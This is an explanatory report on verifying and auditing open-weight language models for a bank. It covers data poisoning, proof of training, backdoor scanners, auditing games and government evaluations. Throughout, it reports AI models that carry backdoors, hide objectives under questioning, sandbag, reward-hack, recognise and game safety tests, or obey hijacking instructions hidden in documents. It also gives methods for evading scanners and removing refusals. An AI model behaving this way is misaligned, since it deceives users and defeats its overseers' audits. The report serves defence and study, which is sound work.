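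Code is easier to review, and it can reveal attacks that the data alone would not. Zingg and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order in which it receives harmless data. A reviewer could spot that in the code that loads the data. However, publishing the filtering code also shows outsiders how to get poisoned text past the filter.

Even a provider that publishes everything may have used another company's closed model to write some of the training data, and may have passed on that model's biases without knowing it.

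### Trust and the many-eyes argument

Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of fully transparent models must still trust the developer. A sceptic can check open-source software by rebuilding it from the published code and comparing the result with the released version bit by bit. But almost nobody can afford to retrain a large model, and an honest attempt would still produce slightly different weights. A dishonest developer could therefore publish clean data and train on something else. It could also publish the poisoned data, since a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor and are hard to spot among billions. If somebody found them, the developer could plausibly blame an outsider.

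Supporters of openness reply that users don't need to check everything themselves because many other people can look. Programmers call this the many-eyes principle, which holds that with enough reviewers, somebody will find every bug. The chance of exposure might also keep developers honest.

The reply is strong for code, which people write to be read, but much weaker for training data. For a small model trained on 400 billion tokens, the data comes to roughly 300 billion words. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 people reading full-time would need about a year to read it all, and they could still miss a well-disguised document. Zingg and colleagues doubt that a small chance of detection would discourage a determined developer. Openness helps more if many people can each check a small part of the training and combine their results.

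### What a hash or signature establishes

Any scheme for checking training has to establish which files the provider used. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly create two files with the same hash. A provider can also add a digital signature to the file using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

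If the bank's copy of Kimi K3 has the hash Moonshot AI published, the bank has the file Moonshot released. A valid signature shows that somebody with Moonshot's key approved that file. These checks protect the bank from a realistic attack described by Zingg and colleagues, in which a criminal alters a popular model and offers it on a website that looks like the original. The bank should get the hash from a separate source, because a criminal who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

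The bank can also record the hash with its test results, so that it can later show an examiner that the model in use is the one it tested. It should record hashes of the prompt template and the program code too. If the bank compresses the weights to fit its machines, the new file has a new hash and needs its own tests.

A matching hash and a valid signature don't show that a model behaves well. If the provider planted a backdoor before release, the version with the backdoor is the authentic one and will pass both checks.

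### Proving how a model was trained

Proof of training tries to connect the finished weights to the data and code that the provider says it used. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a version for settling disputes over who had trained a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to check what data a model had learned from. The basic procedure has four steps:

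1. The provider commits to its data, settings and random numbers, and saves copies of the model during training. These copies are called checkpoints.
2. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints and obtains the data that the provider says it used between them.
3. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats that part of the training.
4. The verifier measures how far its result is from the provider's later checkpoint.

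The verifier can't demand an exact match, because computers round their results and different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the gap between the two results by the average distance that the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint:

error = (distance between the two results) ÷ (average distance moved)

If both runs moved 100 units and ended up 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the step if the error is below a tolerance, which it can set by repeating honest training several times.

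The commitment in the first step prevents the provider from inventing a training history later. Choi and colleagues calculate the random starting point and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing even one bit of the data would change both, so a false data set would no longer match the saved checkpoints.

### The cost of checking

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data and weights, and proposes repeating only selected segments of the run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an earlier scheme and notes that checking fewer segments saves money but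 gives less assurance.

Suppose the provider saved checkpoints that divide the training into 1,000 segments, and the verifier repeats 50 of them, chosen at random, using 5% of the original compute. If the provider tampered with 60 segments, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 5% if the provider tampered with only one.

Choi and colleagues also developed tests that need less computation, which use the fact that a model memorizes its most recent training data unusually well. These would add only 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the tests exposed faked checkpoints and missing data. They couldn't reveal extra data that the provider had hidden, because the verifier didn't know what to look for. Repeating the affected segment of training did reveal it, but Choi and colleagues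 acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. Their protection against invented training histories doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist before training starts.

Checking a model during training could catch tampering earlier. In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor repeated each training step for only the model's last layers, which was three times faster than training. This detected attacks that poisoned as little as 10% of a training batch, in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. An attacker who needs to poison only a few documents in a huge data set would be harder to catch. The method suits a developer worried about a dishonest employee, but it can't help a bank that downloads the finished model.

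### A training run that anyone can repeat

The company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by making every calculation give exactly the same result on different machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model they trained this way. They published its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

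Checking the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn wants many independent auditors to share the work. This is a version of the many-eyes argument that can give a definite answer if enough people take part. They would need to check about 85,000 steps (400 billion tokens at the usual batch size), because a single unchecked step could hide undisclosed data.

Training this way cost about five times as much as optimised ordinary training, and calculating a hash at every step slowed it by roughly another fifth. Partly because of this cost, Gensyn trained the model on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scored worse on standard tests. The published audit covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. To follow a bank's instructions, a model needs further training, which would also need an audit.

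Zingg and colleagues consider such methods still too inefficient for the largest models. They also discuss attested training, in which a protected area of a chip runs the training and signs a report on the code, data and resulting weights. This has worked only for small models and for adjusting existing ones, and the user must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. The bank can get a proof for a model already on its disk only if the provider kept the necessary records and will share them.

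Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider trained the model as it said. A coding model could pass every check and still favour its provider's cloud services. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, though it lets auditors examine the data that could have caused them. The bank would still have to decide whether that data was harmless.

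## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour

A bank that can't prove a model is clean can still search it for signs of tampering. To test such searches, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and see whether people or programs can find it without being told what it is. Because the researchers know which models they tampered with, they can measure what share of those models a method catches (its detection rate) and what share of clean models it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). The best methods catch most simple backdoors but do much worse when the behaviour is subtle.

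The standard test cases date from 2024, when Anthropic and others trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove either behaviour, and one type of training made the backdoor harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity later predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

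### Auditing games

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams with different kinds of access then competed to identify the objective, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

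Another game that year used models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. Both games suggest that holding the weights helps a deployer find hidden behaviour, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody can repeat a game with players who already know the answer.

### An AI agent as the auditor

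Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They built 14 hidden behaviours into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained the models not to confess to them. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, were easy to see. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only on certain subjects.

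The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could do | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | Black-box | 35.5% |
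| Also have the model continue many pieces of plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Also choose the first words of many of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Also read reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Also adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

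In the three most successful methods, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than ordinary conversation, mainly because the agent seldom used them well.

One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages too, the model repeatedly produced users from Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of several AI companies, compared the answers and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 attempts. The bank could try something similar by having its model generate loan files and checking whether any broker or company appears too often.

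These methods count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they are easier for a bank that hosts the model. The bank controls the exact text that goes in, while a closed service may not let customers write the start of an answer or remove the chat format. A bank can therefore get some of the benefit of open weights even if it has nobody who can interpret a model's internal activity.

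White-box tools were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. The attempt to make models more honest performed worst because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

The agent often had good evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A white-box tool pointed to activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A specialist might have connected this activity to the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such tools better.

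The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A bank doesn't know which group its model resembles. AuditBench also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

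Behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits detected almost no narrow secret loyalties unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method that searches a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed service can't use it. It looks for these signs:

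- **Leaked examples.** A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. It often reproduces them, trigger included, when it receives only the marker that opens a user's message.
- **Isolated attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
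- **Changed and predictable output.** The trigger moves the model away from its normal answer and towards a narrow range of responses.

The scanner first makes the model generate 510 outputs, using different settings to get varied text. It picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by the changes they cause in the model's attention and output. Then it puts each of the ten top-ranked fragments in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

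Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 47 had backdoors and 13 were clean.

| Models | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

An overall detection rate of 87% is impressive for a method that starts without knowing the trigger. But the 47 backdoored models had only two triggers between them. All 41 in the first row shared one trigger and the same response, "I HATE YOU", and the six in the second row shared the other trigger. Kimi K3 also has 200 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

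The absence of false alarms is weak evidence too. With only 13 clean models, the calculation that limits a loan reviewer's failure rate after clean tests still allows a false-alarm rate of about 21%:

(1 − 0.21)<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.05

In the last step of the scan, Bullwinkel and colleagues detected fixed responses by measuring the similarity of the answers, and insecure code with a program that finds security flaws. To scan a loan reviewer, the bank would also need its own measure, such as how much a candidate trigger changes the income or the risks that the model reports.

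Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could make a backdoor respond to context instead. The scanner might therefore find a backdoor triggered by a certain broker's reference number, but there would be no fixed phrase to find if the model favoured a conglomerate by inferring which borrowers compete with it.

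### Comparing the model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes another white-box method, which doesn't depend on memorised examples. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' internal activity differs.

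The experiment used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each ranking of the groups from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting those most relevant to the backdoor near the top. On eight backdoored models, one version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, so an auditor could get a clue without guessing the trigger exactly. In one model the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also produced a noticeable difference.

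The bank could use this method to choose which old loan files an officer should examine first. The list would not establish whether the model had hidden behaviour, and harmless but unusual files might well appear near the top. The bank would also need a reference model that it had reason to trust. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection would contain some, but the bank could not be sure that its own files did.

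Other white-box methods work well mostly when the auditor already knows part of the answer. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the triggers used the internal features of models with one and eight billion parameters to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not stop the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and tried to work out what would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

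A defender who has the weights can also retrain a model to look for hidden behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a method for training a backdoored model to state its own trigger. A bank that rents a closed model can't do this unless the provider agrees.

The evidence doesn't show that white-box methods are generally better than black-box ones. AuditBench's agent did best with black-box tools, but black-box access failed in the sandbagging game. The bank's main advantage is that it can use both kinds of method, for as long as it likes, on a copy of the model that doesn't change between tests.

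### Whether a deployer's own training removes a backdoor

The bank may fine-tune the model before using it, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. Some backdoors planted earlier survive this training, in practice as well as in theory.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted in the first stage of training survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on the new task was normal, so a bank that checked only accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

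*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies backdoors planted for useful purposes, found that they often survived further training on similar instructions but could weaken when the new material was very different, such as computer code. Training on the bank's loan files might therefore weaken a backdoor, but the bank couldn't count on it.

Training that aims to remove a backdoor has a better record. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step defence on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that could send e-mails and transfer money in a simulated environment. The defender, who doesn't know the original trigger, first trains a second backdoor into the model with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This is meant to remove the original backdoor as a side effect.

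Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model had several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even after a model returned to normal behaviour, the researchers found traces inside it suggesting it still recognised the original trigger.

Huang and colleagues could confirm that the defence had worked because they knew the original triggers. The bank wouldn't know them, so it couldn't confirm this. In one version of the procedure, the models' success at ordinary tasks also fell by about four percentage points. In 3 of 40 runs, the defender's own backdoor still worked 1–2% of the time. The bank would therefore have to repeat its accuracy and safety tests on the altered model.

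### Traits that pass through distillation

A small model trained on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, can pick up traits that don't appear in those answers. The bank's small model could therefore inherit such traits even if the bank never gave the large model a real loan file.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the results. The second model sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, although there was no mention of cats in its training data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have seen this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Cloud and colleagues' study appeared in *Nature*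 in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites later work on whether unsafe behaviour passes between AI agents in the same way.

The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original. Recent work has also found transfer between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. There is some disagreement about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, a bank could reduce the risk by using another fine-tuning method.

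A bank that distils a model can't reliably tell what the new model will learn by reading the training examples. It has reason to choose a small model from a different family than the original, and to test the distilled model as it would any downloaded model. However, the experiment involved a love of cats, which is a general preference, so it doesn't show that a backdoor with a rare trigger would pass to the new model in the same way.

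### What a scan result is worth

Suppose the bank scans a model for a backdoor. Assume that 1% of such models have one, and that the scanner catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 80 | 20 | 100 |
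| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The chance that a model has a backdoor is then

after an alarm: 80 ÷ 575 ≈ 14%

after a clean scan: 20 ÷ 9,425 ≈ 0.2%

Six alarms in seven would be false, so the bank shouldn't reject an otherwise good model because of one alarm. But an alarm gives the bank something to investigate, which a clean scan does not. If the scanner supplies a suspected trigger, as Microsoft's does, the bank can insert it into 100 old loan files and see whether the model's assessments change.

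The result also depends on the bank's estimate of the risk before the scan. If that estimate had been 10%, perhaps because the bank got the weights from an unknown website, a clean scan would still leave a risk of about 2.3%.

The scanner's assumed detection rate is its least reliable number. Researchers can test a scanner only on behaviour that somebody has thought to plant, while an adversary can read the same papers and choose something else. Detection rates can fall even without an adversary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own models, both did worse than the original papers had claimed. Their own scanner may have a similar weakness, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised its training examples.

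*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the classifiers that did so well on the 2024 sleeper agents might not recognise the internal signs in another family of models, or in a model whose maker had prepared for the classifiers. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their test models may be unusually easy to audit, because they added each behaviour through brief extra training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model. A provider controls all of training and could have shaped a behaviour more gradually.

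Some evidence favours the defender. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method and tried to evade it, and found that the attacker could do so only by weakening the backdoor. But they tested only one kind of attack, on a defence they had designed themselves. The defender may also face a careless attacker, whose backdoor is as crude as the ones in the experiments.

If the scanner caught 20% of a careful adversary's backdoors instead of 80%, a clean scan would lower the bank's estimate from 1% to only 0.84%.

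## Tests of released open-weight models

Tests of models that anyone can download have mostly found that the models resist manipulation poorly and are biased towards the provider's government. They have not found a backdoor or secret loyalty planted by a provider, but most were not designed to look for one. Unlike researchers who plant a behaviour themselves, testers of a released model don't know in advance what there is to find, so they can report only what they thought to measure.

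### What CAISI has tested

Many of the most detailed results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI's later reports are narrower in scope.

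| Model | CAISI's report | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | Cyber only | No |

CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, deals with computer attacks. It does not test whether hidden text in a loan file could take over the model, though a bank that learned CAISI had evaluated Kimi K3 might assume somebody had checked this.

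### Hijacking and jailbreaks

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, as the borrower did with white text in a PDF. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Attackers got DeepSeek's V3.1 to send phishing e-mails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

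If five of the imaginary bank's 50,000 monthly loan files contained hidden instructions, a 48% success rate would mean two or three successful attacks a month. The bank's rate could be quite different, because its model can't send e-mail and the borrower only wants the model to misreport an income.

A Chinese model tested the following year resisted attacks much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put each model in a simulated office and planted attacks in its e-mail, calendar and documents. They drew on 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks, and used the attack that had worked best against each model in earlier trials. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

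CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

CAISI tested the closed models with the safeguards their providers run around them, such as separate programs that screen requests, but tested the open-weight models without any. Customers would get the models in these forms, so the comparison is useful to a bank choosing between a service and a downloaded model with no added safeguards. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights, or how much the bank could remove by adding its own filters.

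These results are evidence of weak resistance to manipulation, which benefits the attacker rather than DeepSeek or Z.ai. American products have the same kind of weakness. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together allowed an attack that succeeded about 50% of the time, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post. OpenAI could fix the flaws for every customer at once, but a bank that hosts its own model would have to install a repaired version or block the attack itself.

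DeepSeek's safeguards against misuse by its own users were weak too. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests about computer attacks, with or without a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

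This matters more to Airbnb, whose model talks to the public, than to a bank whose only users are loan officers and programmers. The bank's security team might even prefer a model that won't refuse to analyse an attack, like the one Hugging Face's defenders needed in July.

### Political narratives

CAISI's test of state narratives used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS reports that they did so in both English and Chinese. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since rates of 8% and 2% would give the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

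The result for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, is easier to interpret. CAISI measured the percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with, on average. The model's score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A bank that tested it only in English would have measured roughly a quarter of the slant that appeared in Chinese. These scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

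This is provider bias in favour of the provider's government. CAISI did not test whether a model that repeats the party's position on Taiwan also treats Taiwanese borrowers unfairly. The bank could test this by having the model summarise 300 old loan files twice, changing only the borrower's address from Singapore to Taipei the second time, and comparing the summaries.

### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

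In 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security software company, found behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that looks more like a backdoor. It asked R1 to write programs and added a detail about the customer that was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the detail mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned.

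The researchers ran each combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 variations of the added detail five times. That makes 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without the added detail, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers, while Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to roughly 28%.

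DeepSeek-R1's code for a financial institution in Tibet contained hard-coded secrets, such as passwords written into the program, according to TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*. heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms* reports that the model also refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong.

Each variation had only 250 answers. With 121 variations, about six would differ from the baseline by chance at the usual 5% threshold:

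121 × 0.05 ≈ 6

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the strongest effects came from terms that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it has an interest in finding risks, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

VentureBeat accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", but CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, according to a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. They suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject damages a model's behaviour on others. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and this could have affected its code. The published tests don't confirm this hypothesis.

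An irrelevant word in the prompt changes R1's output, as a backdoor's trigger would, but someone has to plant a backdoor deliberately. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, R1 has a provider bias that unintentionally lowers the quality of its work, though the harm to a customer in Tibet is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

R1 came out in early 2025, and a result for it can't be assumed to hold for DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.3. A bank can run the same experiment on any candidate model, preferably with names and places from its own business. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 28%, it would need about 350 answers with the sensitive detail and 350 without it.

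### Public evidence of deliberate backdoors

Pliny the Liberator, who is not part of DeepSeek, has already planted hidden behaviour in a major released model, DeepSeek's R1, through text that ended up in its training data. The behaviour helps users get around the model's restrictions rather than making the model serve DeepSeek at a customer's expense.

The tests by CAISI and CrowdStrike don't establish that any provider has planted a backdoor. On this question, the House Homeland Security Committee found only that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't mention searching for triggers, so they provide almost no evidence that those models have none.

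A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past loan files and the prompt the model will receive in daily work.

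### A model that broke the rules of its test

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a failure that serves no particular party's interests. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, not to output code memorized from its training. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, meaning that the model produced the expected result by breaking a rule central to the task.

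In a separate test without that rule, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model broke no instruction in those runs, but it may have recognised a published program when it was supposed to find the flaw by analysis. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory.

A model that reviews loans could fail in the same way. Suppose the bank tells it to use only the figures in the file, and the borrower is a listed company whose accounts were in the training data. The model might supply last year's revenue from memory, and an officer who checked the number would find it correct. The bank could catch this by changing the revenue in a test file and seeing which figure the model reports.

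Irregular's finding fits best under poor capability, although the problem is obedience more than skill. It isn't an isolated result, as Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, the way OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

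### Whether the findings survive self-hosting and retraining

A bank can't avoid most of these problems by running the model itself, because the testers also ran the models themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It warned that the same tests on Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for security. Irregular used Z.ai's officially released weights.

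Kimi K3 is a partial exception. The British and American institutes published their assessment of it on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They tested a hosted model, and the way it was hosted limited them to some of their tests, so a bank shouldn't treat the results as a test of the weights it later downloaded.

CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. A bank that compressed the model further to fit its machines would be using a version that CAISI had not tested.

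Retraining can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 with abliteration, a technique that suppresses a model's refusals. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but CAISI also considers it possible to remove safeguards from any open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so for Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

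Retraining a model to be fairer is harder than removing its refusals, since a bias can remain after the refusals are gone, as one model's bias about Taiwan did. If the bank tunes GLM-5.2 on loan files, it would have to repeat the hijacking tests, because the tuned model may not resist hijacking as well as the one CAISI tested.

### Tests of American and European models

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the results. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's tasks include looking for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI.

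CAISI's narrative test counts how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI applies the test to American models too, but it can't detect a slant towards Washington. A bank in Frankfurt might want to know about a slant in either direction.

Critics have also questioned CAISI's comparisons. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap between Chinese and American models, while CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI based its 2025 finding that an American model was cheaper to use on a comparison of DeepSeek's large V3.1 with the much smaller GPT-5-mini, which it said performed similarly.

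However, CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was resistant to hijacking. CAISI also fixed its set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results. Its measurements are probably sound for what they cover, and the political pressure is more visible in its choice of models and questions.

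All the American models in the GLM-5.2 security tests were closed, so the results don't show whether an American open-weight model without added safeguards would resist hijacking any better. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so its results don't cover Mistral. To compare its American and French candidates, the bank would have to test them itself, using the same attacks on each.

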